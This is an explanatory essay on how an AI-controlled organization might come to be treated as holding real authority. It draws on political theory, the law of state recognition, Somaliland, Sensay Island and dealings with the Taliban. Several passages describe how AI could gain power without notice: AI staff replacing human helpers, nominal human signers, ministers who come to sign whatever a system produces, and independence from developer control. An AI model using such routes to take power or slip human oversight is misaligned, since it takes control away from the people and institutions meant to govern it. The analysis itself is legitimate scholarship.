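# How an AI-controlled organization could come to be recognized as holding real authority

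## What does it mean to recognize an organization as an authority?

In law and politics, recognition is an act or course of conduct by which others accept an entity as holding a certain status, such as that of a state, a government or a legal person. An entity's formal status often differs from the power it has in practice. Deng Xiaoping in China and Manuel Noriega in Panama controlled their countries for years without holding the constitutional office that would have entitled them to do so. Conversely, some states treat governments in exile as the lawful governments of countries where hardly anyone carries out their orders. Lawyers call authority de jure if a legal system confers it, whether or not anyone obeys it, and de facto if people obey and acknowledge it in practice, whether or not any law confers it.

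An AI-controlled organization is one in which AI systems make the important decisions, regardless of which humans its official documents name. It might be a company, a fund, a charity or a public agency. Could such an organization come to hold de facto authority without a grant from any parliament or court? No AI-controlled organization is known to govern people in this way today. The long history of breakaway states, juntas and exiled governments shows how such bodies can gain acceptance without a grant. Little published work connects that history with AI, so most of the links between them are inferences from analogy.

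### Power, authority and legitimacy

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. A sole supplier that dictates prices to its customers has power. Weber used a narrower term, *Herrschaft* (translated as "imperative control"), for the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. An employer who tells workers how to do a job has this kind of authority, even though the workers freely agreed to their contracts.

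Weber used the example of a bank to distinguish market power from authority. A big bank that forces smaller banks into a cartel has only used its market position. If its managers can give the other banks orders, expect them to obey whatever the orders contain, and supervise the results, the bank has gained authority over them. Weber added that the transition is gradual and that it is often impossible to draw a sharp line in actual cases.

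Obedience in this sense differs from taking good advice. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis gains a reason to believe something, and philosophers call the doctor a theoretical authority. A practical authority gives people reasons to act simply by issuing a direction. A firm that follows an AI system's forecasts because they have been accurate treats the system as a theoretical authority. It would treat the system as a practical authority if it carried out the system's instructions without asking whether they were sensible.

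Most political philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean an actual right to rule, while many sociologists use it to mean a widespread belief that someone has that right. If soldiers drive an elected president abroad, the president may still have the right to rule even though nobody at home obeys. Recognition differs from both kinds of legitimacy because it consists of what others do. A foreign ministry that accepts the new rulers' ambassador has recognized them by its conduct, but this doesn't settle whether they deserve to rule.

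According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a body has authority in fact, or de facto authority, when it claims a right to rule and to create obligations, and enough people acquiesce. The encyclopedia's *Authority* (2004) adds that people obey because many of them, or an important group such as state officials, believe that the body has this right. On Raz's account, a binding direction also excludes some other reasons from consideration. An employee whose manager has told her to do a job one way stops weighing whether another way would be quicker, though she may still refuse if the job is dangerous or immoral.

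According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, Thomas Hobbes and the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that a group is an authority in fact if it keeps public order and secures obedience through commands backed by sanctions, whatever its subjects think of it.

An AI-controlled organization that punished reliably and kept order could count as an authority for Hobbes but as a mere power for Raz. Raz's definition is also hard to apply to such an organization because it might never claim a right to rule. It might present each instruction as a service or a term of use. Weber observed that human rulers and their staff often appear formally as the servants or agents of those they rule, and he thought this did nothing to disprove that they rule. The most useful definition for AI therefore keeps the attitude Raz describes but does not require an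 announced claim. An organization is an authority if others treat its directions as binding, whatever it calls itself.

### Why rulers need belief

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Even a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor, who might drive harmless subjects like beasts, had to lead his own guards by their opinion. Hume divided opinion into two kinds. Opinion of interest is the belief that government is generally beneficial, and that the existing one is as beneficial as any other that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is belief about who is entitled to power and to property. Hume treated fear and the hope of reward as secondary because both depend on authority that already exists. One man can overpower few people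 by his own strength, so people fear a tyrant largely because they expect others to obey him.

Weber similarly argued that ruling many people normally requires a staff, and that custom and personal advantage do not reliably hold a staff together without some belief in the ruler's legitimacy.

Both arguments assume that a ruler needs human helpers. An organization whose clerks, analysts and inspectors are AI agents has fewer people to persuade. Weber allowed that a ruling group can drop even the pretence of legitimacy if it is sure enough of its staff and its subjects are helpless. By extension, an AI staff might be more dependable than any praetorian guard, though only if the agents reliably do what the organization's controlling system directs. Human opinion still matters, however, as long as humans run the banks, courts, registries and power stations the organization depends on.

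Weber also classified authority by why people believe in it. Traditional authority rests on reverence for old customs, charismatic authority on devotion to an exceptional individual, and legal authority on belief in a set of rules and in the right of officeholders under those rules to give orders. A new AI-run organization has no old customs to draw on. It might gain something like charisma by doing things no human can, but Weber observed that charismatic leaders tend to lose their followers if they fail for long.

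Legal authority seems the easier kind for an AI system to inherit. Weber wrote that under legal authority, people owe obedience to the impersonal order rather than to the individual in office, and only within the sphere that the rules define. People who obey an office seldom ask who drafted its instructions. This suggests that an AI system that came to make an existing office's decisions could receive the obedience people already give the office, at least until someone asked whether the rules allowed it.

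Hobbes and Hume both thought that people generally owe obedience to a state that secures enough peace and public benefit. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, disputes that good results bring recognition, citing social media as evidence. Platforms gave people far wider access to speech and audiences, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions on content decisions. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company moderates speech, but not why it should hold that power at all.

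The example supports a narrower conclusion than Abiri draws. The platforms' rules stayed in force while users disputed them. People will keep complying with a power they do not consider rightful when they would lose a lot by leaving, and an AI-controlled organization could operate on that kind of compliance for a long time.

### A legal person is not yet an authority

Being accepted as a legal person is different from being accepted as an authority, though the two are easily confused. Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts, and suing or being sued. A shell company that owns one warehouse has full legal personality, but nobody has to follow its directions on anything beyond its own property and contracts. A militia commander whose curfew a whole district obeys has authority, even if the militia has no legal existence.

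Weber's example of the wage contract shows why enforceable rights are not enough to give someone authority. A worker can ask a court to make an employer pay, but this does not give the worker authority over the employer, because the binding order comes from the court. The same is true of a company that sues over an unpaid invoice, whether humans or AI systems manage it.

Companies direct their own employees, so an AI-controlled company that hired people would have some authority over them from the first day, within the limits of the job and for as long as they chose to stay. It would not have authority over people who never agreed to work for it. Whether an AI-run body could gain legal personality under company law and whether it could qualify as a state are separate legal questions, and gaining either status would not make anyone obey it.

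Property can still lead to authority. Hume observed that a class with a great deal of property but no share of power under the original constitution has no pretext for taking charge of public affairs. But if the constitution gives that class even a small share, it can gradually extend its authority until its power matches its property, as he thought the House of Commons had done. By analogy, a wealthy AI-controlled company with a minor public function would be more of a concern than one with none.

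*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes some advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor, beside people, the state and enterprises. This description is based on the systems' function and does not attribute personhood to them. The paper's examples include systems that screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute financial trades. These systems have power over outcomes, but the examples fall short of authority because, for instance, a person who is refused a loan has not been told what to do.

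### Who does the recognizing

Governments, officials, and ordinary people and firms can all recognize an organization, in different ways. A government accepts the organization's status and deals with it accordingly. Officials such as judges and registrars give its acts legal effect by entering its name in a register, enforcing its contracts or upholding its orders. People and firms do what it directs. Philosophers make a related distinction between subjects, who owe a legitimate authority obedience, and outsiders such as foreign states, who usually owe it only non-interference.

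The groups need not agree. A government in exile is recognized by other governments but has little compliance at home. A de facto regime governs territory, often with the compliance of the people there, but without general recognition as its lawful government. The shell company is listed in the register but has neither recognition from governments nor compliance from a population. Calling an organization "recognized" therefore tells readers little unless the writer also says who recognizes it, and as what.

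Compliance is the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose the chair of a board proposes a meeting time, asks for objections and hears none. The silence counts as consent. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagined a window washer swinging in and making the same proposal. Silence would not count as consent then, because the window washer has no standing to ask. The philosopher A. John Simmons set further conditions on silent consent. Everyone must understand the conduct as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, giving it must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be prohibitive.

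Consent must meet those conditions before it could create a right to rule, but recognition requires much less. Weber observed that a claim to authority can be treated as valid even when people feign loyalty, obey for gain, or submit because they see no alternative. A supplier who accepts an AI-run organization's rules to get paid has not consented in Simmons's sense, but the next supplier will see that acceptance and may expect others to go along too. Hume's tyrant depends on the same kind of expectation.

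### Degrees of AI control

AI control of an organization comes in degrees. The scale below is an analytic device that isn't drawn from any statute or study, and its examples are hypothetical.

| Step | Arrangement | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI advises | Managers of a fund read a system's forecasts and then choose the investments |
| 2 | AI decides and a human can refuse | The system selects each trade, and a manager can block it |
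| 3 | AI decides and a nominal human signs | A director signs whatever the system produces, without judging it |
| 4 | AI decides and no human owns or directs it | The system controls the accounts, and no person can claim the profits or change its goals |

A nominal human signs or holds office for an organization but does not make its decisions. The scale describes who decides inside the organization, which is separate from the organization's standing with outsiders. For example, a fund that no human owns or directs might only trade, while a ministry whose AI system only advises might govern millions of people.

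An organization can also move along the scale without changing any documents. A manager who has the power to block trades, but has not blocked one in two years and no longer reads them, has in effect become a nominal human. This kind of neglect leaves decisions to the AI if they go ahead unless the manager objects, but it stops the system if nothing can happen without the manager's approval.

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) studies this gap between documented and practised authority in firms that use AI agents. The paper proposes a score for the gap, but no pilot has tested it yet. Drawing on Weber, Shariff argues that such agents shift leverage to whoever sets their objectives and permissions. If so, investigators can look for that person even behind a nominal director, unless no human owns or directs the system.

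### What AI agents can do in December 2026

Consumer agents still rank low on this scale when they spend money. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes the company's "dots" as personal assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities. A dot may detect a price drop on a television its user bought, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature called Wallet, and dots will soon have their own email addresses. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. An agent with a login, an email address and a means of payment has most of what it needs to deal with a counterparty (anyone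 on the other side of a transaction).

Developers run agents singly or in large teams, and agents are finishing longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rated public models on a large suite of tasks and scored each task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it. METR's original results showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update finds that exponential gains continue on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The tasks models can complete are shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's measure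 are 33 times the task length OpenAI observes internally and 41 times Google's.

AI models also lag in judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Directing an organization for years takes a lot of that kind of judgment. Agents can already do much of an organization's work, but there is much less evidence that they could direct one unaided.

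### What an analogy with states can show

The history of states can show that people sometimes come to accept an authority that no one granted, and that control, legal status and obedience can belong to different bodies at the same time. It can also show whose conduct mattered when an unrecognized ruler gained or failed to gain standing. It cannot show how likely any of this is for AI, or what a court would decide. States have territory and a population, and the governments that recognize them are their peers. An AI-controlled organization may have no territory, and would seek acceptance from institutions unlike itself.

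Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of an "analogy trap" in AI policy, in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and overlook whatever that category leaves out. They cite digital currencies, which American authorities have treated as property for tax purposes, as commodities, and as securities when they meet the test for an investment contract. Likening an AI-controlled organization to a state carries the same risk if people draw legal conclusions from the comparison.

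The safer course is to ask why each practice of recognition exists and whether that reason still applies when an AI system controls the organization. A court may uphold land titles that an unlawful regime registered because families have relied on them, and those families would need secure titles just as much if an AI system had run the registry. A government may recognize a breakaway state because its people have a right to govern themselves, but an AI-controlled organization has no people of its own for whom it could claim that right.

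## What tests do states apply to a new state or government, and could an AI-run one pass?

A foreign ministry that faces new rulers has to decide whether the territory they hold is a state and whether they are its government. *Recognition of states and governments* (Crawford, 2019) describes the state as the legal entity that holds rights and owes debts, and the government as normally only its representative. A ministry may therefore refuse to deal with a junta without doubting that the country exists, and a country with no recognized government still keeps its title to its land. A territory that others do not accept as a state is in a weaker position, because it may be unclear what law applies there.

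An AI-run polity, meaning a community whose government is an AI-controlled organization, could therefore seek recognition from other states either as a new state or as an existing state with a new government. The tests for a new state are much harder to pass.

### The four Montevideo criteria

The usual test for a new state comes from the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty among American states. It lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Tekuya's *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition* calls these the most widely accepted criteria and explains that some are easy to meet. International law sets no minimum population, and Vatican City counts as a state with about 503 people. Borders may be in dispute, provided the government has effective control of a consistent area. Effective control means that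 the government can govern in fact, that people generally obey it, and that it has some prospect of lasting.

Other states must not recognize a territory as a state before it meets the criteria. They must also withhold recognition from some situations that arise from unlawful acts, such as Iraq's annexation of Kuwait.

### Does recognition create a state?

Lawyers disagree about what recognition adds once an entity has met the criteria. On the declaratory theory, recognition only acknowledges a state that already exists. The best argument for this theory is that, if it were false, a government could deprive its neighbor of statehood by refusing to recognize it, and might then claim that the law no longer stopped it from annexing the neighbor's land. States do not behave as if refusing recognition had this effect. Crawford points out that certain Arab states have long denied Israel recognition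 while holding it accountable under humanitarian and human rights law, which makes sense only if Israel has a state's duties whether or not they recognize it.

Under the constitutive theory, an entity has no rights as a state until other states recognize it. The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht defended this view. He argued that someone has to decide whether a community qualifies as a state, which involves difficult questions of fact and law, and that existing states must do it because no impartial international body exists to decide. He added that they have a legal duty to recognize a community that qualifies. Critics replied that this duty undermines the theory, because if states must recognize any community that meets the test, then meeting the test, not recognition, is what makes it a state.

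Under the constitutive theory, it is also unclear how many recognitions are enough. Some writers propose admission to the United Nations as the threshold, but the two Koreas waited about 43 years for admission, and the theory cannot explain their status during that time.

Crawford rejects the constitutive theory but admits that statehood is worth little if nobody will treat the entity as a state. These positions are compatible because basic rights, such as protection against invasion, do not depend on recognition, but other governments can refuse embassies and bilateral treaties. By extension, an AI-run polity that met the criteria would have those basic rights even if no government recognized it. However, Lauterpacht's argument that someone must judge whether the criteria are met is unusually strong in this case, because outsiders would struggle to establish who was actually governing.

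### Effective control and the Tinoco arbitration

To pass the test for governments, a government must in fact have secure control of all or most of the state's territory. The leading case arose in Costa Rica. In January 1917 the secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the army and navy to seize power from President Alfredo González. He then won a presidential election by about 61,000 votes to 259 and brought in a new constitution. Tinoco left for Europe in August 1919, and his government fell the next month. In 1922 the Congress of the restored government annulled all contracts between Tinoco's executive and private persons.

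Two British companies stood to lose: the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in banknotes from the Tinoco period, and an oil company with a concession from Tinoco's government. Britain took up their claims, and the two countries appointed William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never led a real government because he came to power in violation of the 1871 constitution. It also argued that Britain could not rely on the acts of a government it had refused to recognize.

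Taft rejected both arguments in his award, which appears in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923). He asked whether everyone within Tinoco's reach recognized his control and whether any rival claimed to be the government. For two years the courts sat, Congress legislated, and no revolutionary disorder broke out. Taft held that the breach of the old constitution was irrelevant, since otherwise no revolution could produce a government. He concluded that Tinoco's had been "an actual sovereign government" and then examined each claim on its merits.

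Twenty states had recognized Tinoco's regime, including Germany, Spain, Brazil and Mexico. The United States had not, and its wartime allies Britain, France and Italy had probably followed its lead. Taft accepted that a refusal to recognize a regime is usually good evidence that it lacks independence and control. But the United States had announced within two weeks of the coup that it would recognize only a government elected by legal means. Its refusal was based on how Tinoco had taken power, so it was little evidence of whether he was running the country. Taft therefore held that his own country's policy could not outweigh the evidence of Tinoco's control. Britain's earlier refusal counted as evidence against Britain's case but did not bar Britain from bringing it.

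By the same reasoning, if foreign states refused to recognize an AI-run government because they objected in principle to rule by machines, their refusal would be weak evidence that it lacked control. A refusal based on a finding that a company abroad was giving the orders would be much stronger evidence.

### Why many states stopped announcing recognition

American policy toward Tinoco made recognition depend on constitutional conduct. The five Central American republics had similarly agreed in a 1907 treaty not to recognize anyone who took power by coup until freely elected representatives had reorganized the country. Such policies give foreign governments a say in who rules. In 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, rejected the practice. Under the Estrada doctrine, a government keeps or withdraws its diplomats as it sees fit, without judging a new regime's right to rule. Crawford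 links the doctrine with automatic recognition of whoever governs in fact, and approves of its aim of reducing interference.

In 1980, Britain stopped announcing its recognition of governments because people had taken the announcements as signs of approval. It said it would decide how to deal with an unconstitutional regime by assessing whether the regime effectively controlled the territory and seemed likely to keep control. Many of Britain's allies already followed this approach, which also helps explain how governments can deal with the Taliban without declaring them Afghanistan's lawful rulers.

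British judges still had to know who could act for a foreign country. In *Republic of Somalia v Woodhouse Drake and Carey*, the judge said that if the British government has not said who that is, a court should consider whether the regime is the constitutional government, how extensive and stable its administration is, what dealings the British government has with it, and, in marginal cases, the attitude of other states. Britain has also made exceptions to its policy. During the Libyan conflict, it certified that it regarded the National Transitional Council as Libya's government, which gave the council access to Libyan accounts in English banks.

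None of the judge's factors concerns whether the rulers are human. A foreign ministry that never announces recognition also has no set occasion to investigate who makes another government's decisions. An AI-run government might therefore find it easier to deal with states that follow the Estrada doctrine than with states that still formally declare recognition.

### Somaliland

Somaliland, on the Gulf of Aden, is the clearest current example of a territory with its own government and very little recognition. The former British protectorate became independent in June 1960, won recognition from 35 states, and within days joined its southern neighbor to form Somalia. It declared independence again in May 1991, after the dictator Siad Barre fell, and has since had its own government, currency, armed forces and elections. *Legality of Israel’s Recognition of Somaliland* (Alemnow, 2026) argues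 that Somaliland is dissolving a union rather than seceding, partly because the two sides never ratified the same act of union.

Several governments considered recognizing Somaliland when they wanted access to the sea. Germany considered it in 2002 and Egypt in 2019, both in connection with a naval base at the port of Berbera. Ethiopia promised recognition in 2024 in exchange for a 50-year lease on 20 kilometers of coast, but later agreed to respect Somalia's sovereignty after Turkey mediated. On December 26, 2025, Israel became the first country to recognize Somaliland since 1991 (Majumdar, 2025, *Israel becomes first nation to recognize Somaliland*). Israel said Somaliland met the Montevideo criteria.

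The African Union objected at once. Eleven days later its Peace and Security Council issued the *Communique on the preservation of the sovereignty, territorial integrity, unity, and stability* (2026), which declared Israel's recognition void and demanded that Israel revoke it. The council relied on a pledge that African leaders made in Cairo in 1964 to respect the colonial borders their countries had at independence. The pledge was meant to discourage secession and annexation. Somaliland's supporters can answer that its border with Somalia is also colonial. Tekuya concludes that the rule, now part of the African Union's founding treaty, binds African states but not Israel. Eritrea in 1993 and South Sudan in 2011 both became independent with the consent of the states they left.

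Tekuya and Alemnow both find that Somaliland meets all four criteria, although Tekuya puts its population at 6.2 million and Alemnow at 3.8 million. Hoehne (2026), in *Why the US should not recognize Somaliland*, disputes how much territory it controls. Hoehne writes that Somaliland never really held the east, apart from the town of Lasanod between 2007 and 2022, and that clan militias defeated its army there in 2023. A separate administration that Somalia recognizes now governs the area. This seriously weakens Somaliland's claim to the east, but not necessarily its claim to be a state, since the test requires control of a consistent area rather than of every district it claims.

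Israel was still the only country that recognized Somaliland in mid-October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026). Somaliland had opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June, and its president had received the Israeli ambassador's credentials by November 1, allAfrica reported. President Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" at an Ohio rally in October but, allAfrica noted, did not announce recognition. Senator Ted Cruz urged the State Department to act on the remark. Instead, the United States restated its position that Somaliland belongs to Somalia, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

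Somaliland governed itself for 34 years before any member of the United Nations recognized it, mainly because other states were reluctant to change existing borders. An AI-run breakaway region would meet the same resistance, and might also face objections to its ruler. Yet the bargaining over Berbera suggests that a single government might recognize such a region despite the others' opposition if the region had something that government badly wanted.

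### Could servers or online residents make a state?

No court or foreign ministry is known to have applied the Montevideo criteria to an AI-run polity, so any answer extends the ordinary rules to new facts. The population criterion is easy to meet if people live in the territory, because residents count no matter who governs them. Online residents do not count in the same way. Tekuya reads the criterion as requiring a stable population within a defined territory. Someone in Warsaw who registers on a polity's website is still subject to Polish law, courts and police.

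AI agents are no better a substitute. An operator can start ten thousand copies of a model and delete them the same day, so a large number of agents is not evidence of a stable community. Even agents that ran for years would not obviously qualify, since the law of statehood developed around human communities.

Owning servers does not give an organization territory either. A company that owns a data center in Iceland can keep strangers out, but only under Icelandic law, and Icelandic police can enter with a warrant. Statehood requires control that doesn't derive from another state's permission. Moving offshore has not solved this problem for human founders. The Principality of Sealand has occupied a disused naval platform off England since 1967. McBride reports in *He declared a new country governed by AI* that it has a royal family, passports and an American football team, but no state recognizes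 it.

### Must a government consist of human beings?

The Montevideo Convention requires a "government" without specifying that it be human. Its drafters had no reason in 1933 to consider a non-human one, so the wording is weak evidence either way. Taft's test is more useful because it concerns what a government does. An AI system could pass it if courts, police and officials carried out its directions, the public generally complied, and no rival government operated in the territory. If effectiveness were the only test, a government would probably not need to consist of human beings.

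States act through people, who sign treaties, receive ambassadors and answer complaints, but in an AI-run state human officials could do all this on the AI system's instructions. The resulting obligations would belong to the state rather than to the officials. A human could serve as nominal head of state.

A more serious objection is that statehood exists so that peoples can govern themselves, and a people ruled by a machine does not. This is a better argument against an AI's right to rule than against the claim that it governs, because effective control has never required democracy. Tinoco's regime, for example, began with a coup. Other states could still make their dealings with an AI-run government conditional on democratic rule, much as the European Community set conditions for recognizing the new states that emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Such conditions would limit the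 government's embassies and treaties but would not settle whether it was in control.

The fourth criterion, capacity for foreign relations, also looks achievable. Long before Israel recognized it, Somaliland had offices in London and Washington, agreements with Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, and passports that Kenya and South Africa accepted. An AI system could negotiate similar arrangements, but it would need to be free to make its own commitments, which depends on whether anyone outside the polity controls it.

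### Independence and the law on puppet states

A regime can govern efficiently and still fail the test if an outside power makes its decisions. Lawyers call this a puppet state. Crawford notes that when a government recognizes a puppet state as part of a policy of aggression, the legal consequences come from the breaches of international law involved. Alemnow cites Northern Cyprus, which emerged after Turkey invaded the island in 1974, as an entity that foreign intervention created and that other states may not lawfully recognize.

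Courts have sometimes had to decide whether to treat a dependent regime's acts as those of the state that controls it. In the *Carl Zeiss* case, the House of Lords treated East Germany, which Britain did not recognize, as a subordinate organ of the Soviet Union. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Ciskei, one of the nominally independent "homelands" that apartheid South Africa set up for black people. In an American case over two valuable paintings, an East German government agency formally became a separate legal person so that it could take part. The court found that this did not affect East Germany's control over the agency and denied the agency standing.

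The British cases are an imperfect guide to who actually makes decisions. Crawford describes their reasoning as virtually a legal fiction, which let judges give effect to East German acts without contradicting the government's policy of non-recognition. The American case is a better model for AI because the court looked beyond the new legal form to see who was in control.

For an AI-run polity, the outside power might be a cloud host or an AI developer. The puppet-state cases concern foreign states, so applying them to a private company is an inference. Dependence alone should not disqualify the polity, since many recognized states rely on others for energy or defense. A host that threatened to cut off the servers would have similar leverage to those suppliers, but unusually strong, because the cutoff would stop the government itself.

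A developer would have a less familiar kind of power. It could change the government's aims by retraining the model or rewriting its standing instructions, without having to threaten or persuade anyone. A polity whose developer did this regularly would in effect be a puppet. It is unclear from the cases whether the same would be true if the developer had this power but never used it. A cautious foreign ministry would probably want evidence that the developer no longer had it.

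The polity could reduce both risks by having its own engineers run and maintain a model with publicly available weights on its own hardware. But those engineers would control the model's objectives and permissions. If they used that control to steer decisions, the polity might well be independent, but the engineers would be its real government.

### Sensay Island

One micronation, or small self-declared country, already has a government of chatbots modeled on historical figures. Dan Thomson, the founder of the AI company Sensay, declared it on an island he claims to have acquired in the Philippine province of Palawan in 2025. Its council has 17 members, including Marcus Aurelius as president, according to VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?*. Residents are supposed to submit proposals, which the chatbots debate and vote on.

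The island's only resident is a groundskeeper named Mike. Thomson told CNN that about 12,000 people had registered an interest in becoming residents, but he expects most of the "population" to be e-residents. The claim to territory is also weak. Thomson said he held a lease and development rights, but did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm the documents. Even a valid lease would only give him a right under Philippine law. No state recognizes the island as a country.

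The council also lacks effective control, because its votes have no effect until humans act on them. Thomson admitted that it is difficult to find an impartial person willing to "follow every decision to the letter." He expects the council to need fewer people as AI systems get crypto wallets and bank cards and can hire contractors. Some agents can already make purchases, so that part of his forecast is plausible. Contractors could carry out the council's decisions, but hiring them would not give it authority over anyone else.

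The council is also not independent of the people who built it. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sees a contradiction in a single company and founder creating a government that they call democratic. To Vima reports that nine elected residents will be able to overturn the council's decisions through a Human Override Assembly, which would give humans final authority if it worked as described. The island has one inhabitant, so most of the assembly's seats would have to go to people who live elsewhere.

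### Independence is the hardest criterion

Sensay Island falls short on every criterion, but mostly for reasons that would disqualify any micronation. Founders who start from nothing usually fail first on territory, because existing states already claim nearly all habitable land. A breakaway region such as Somaliland could avoid this problem. If it handed its administration to an AI system, it would keep its land, people and police, but it would still have to show that the system took no orders from its developer or host. Independence is therefore the hardest criterion for an AI-run polity to meet. It is also the hardest to verify, since a developer's control over a model can be far less visible than a foreign garrison.

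An AI system that came to run an existing state would not have to meet the tests for a new state. Taft's award quotes the American jurist John Bassett Moore, who wrote that a monarchy may become a republic, or a republic a monarchy, while the nation keeps its rights and obligations. The population, borders and treaties would already be in place. If the system took power through an open coup, foreign governments would still have to judge whether it had effective control. But if elected ministers stayed in office and gradually came to sign whatever it produced, foreign governments would see no change of government to assess, and their ambassadors would stay accredited to the same head of state.

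## How do rulers without formal recognition come to be dealt with as governments?

The Taliban seized Kabul on August 15, 2021. President Ashraf Ghani left the country, and no serious rival has claimed to govern it since. Even so, almost all foreign governments declined to recognize the Taliban government. *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that Russia was still the only state to recognize it as of November 2026. Three states had recognized the Taliban's first regime, which lasted from 1996 to 2001. *Russia first country to recognize Taliban rule* (Godbole, 2025) lists them as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan.

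Fewer states formally recognize the Taliban now than in the 1990s, but their standing has improved. Their first regime was a pariah, while the present one has ambassadors abroad, trade deals and a steady flow of foreign visitors.

### From practical contact to formal recognition

Contact usually begins with a problem that only the people holding the territory can solve. In October 2021 Italy's deputy foreign minister, Marina Sereni, said that Italy did not aim to recognize the Taliban but had to talk to someone to get aid to Afghans. *The Non-Recognition of the Taliban Government of Afghanistan* (Italy's Practice, 2022) quotes the remark and observes that even indirect dialogue could raise doubts about whether Italy was implicitly recognizing the regime.

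Other European governments later had a similar reason to deal with the Taliban, because they wanted to deport Afghans. They cannot do this without coordinating with the Taliban, as Hameed Hakimi of the think tank Chatham House points out in *Afghanistan's Taliban 'Here To Stay' As It Gains De Facto International Acceptance*. In June 2026 a Taliban delegation flew to Brussels to discuss returns with 15 European Union countries, according to AFP's *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy* (2026).

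Contact leads to working agreements, since deportation flights and border crossings need rules. Zelin's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* (2026), an analysis for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, lists several larger deals with the Taliban. The United Arab Emirates signed a $10 billion investment memorandum, the Dubai port company DP World agreed to run two border crossings, and Kazakhstan committed $500 million to a railway.

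Governments with this much business want a permanent envoy. An ambassador takes up a post by presenting credentials, a formal letter of appointment, to the host government. China's ambassador did this in Kabul in September 2023, and President Xi Jinping accepted the credentials of a Taliban ambassador the following January.

Some governments also set up standing joint bodies. In the year to August 2026, the Taliban mentioned for the first time a working group with Kyrgyzstan, a commission with Kazakhstan and a trade council with Uzbekistan. Such bodies give officials a routine reason to meet, so a minister no longer has to decide each time whether to deal with the regime.

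Formal recognition comes last, if at all, and the earlier steps don't always come in the same order. Kazakhstan, for example, has a commission with the Taliban but is not among the four countries that IANS lists as having accepted a Taliban ambassador's credentials.

### Where implied recognition begins

Recognition can be explicit, as when a foreign ministry issues a statement, or implied, as when others infer it from a government's conduct. Such an inference can be wrong because the conduct may have another explanation. *Engagement without recognition* (Ker-Lindsay, 2015) examines how far governments can go in dealing with breakaway states before others infer recognition.

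Whether one government has recognized another depends mostly on what it intends. In 1963 the United States joined a nuclear test ban treaty to which East Germany was also a party, but President Kennedy told reporters that recognition was a matter of intent and that the United States did not intend to recognize East Germany. Ker-Lindsay concludes that "there cannot be accidental recognition." A government that keeps saying it does not recognize another has not done so, unless it takes an unmistakable step such as appointing an ambassador or opening an embassy.

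Diplomats who deal with an unrecognized government have many ways to make credible their denial that they are recognizing it. They call the head of the breakaway Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus the leader of the Turkish Cypriot community, never the president, and often meet Turkish Cypriot politicians at party headquarters. When the British foreign secretary Jack Straw visited the presidential palace, the Foreign Office described it as the office of the Turkish Cypriot leader. Serbia regards Kosovo as its own territory but attends regional meetings with it, because an asterisk beside Kosovo's name leads to a footnote saying that the name does not prejudge Kosovo's status.

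Greece has taken this approach about as far as possible. In March 2013 its foreign minister received Kosovo's foreign minister at the ministry in Athens, used his official title and agreed to the opening of a Kosovo trade office. Greece repeated in the press release that it did not recognize Kosovo.

Governments dealing with the Taliban use similar methods. Many run their embassies in Kabul through a chargé d'affaires, a lower-ranking head of mission who does not have to present credentials to the host government, according to the American broadcaster VOA. IANS's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026) reports that Norway and Nicaragua have appointed ambassadors to Afghanistan who live elsewhere. Qatar has an ambassador in Kabul, but its Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the Taliban as a caretaker government when it announced the delivery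 of his credentials in *Acting Foreign Minister in Afghan Caretaker Government Receives Qatari Ambassador's Copy* (2025).

China's dealings with the Taliban are harder to distinguish from recognition. Chinese officials called the acceptance of a Taliban ambassador a "normal diplomatic arrangement." Hayyar argues in *Does a Doorkeeper Stand Before the Law?* that China can hardly deny having recognized the Taliban by implication, because its own ambassador had already presented credentials to them. China's best defense is that an ambassador represents one state to another and that its relations with the Afghan state were never interrupted, but it still had to choose who would receive the credentials, and it chose the Taliban.

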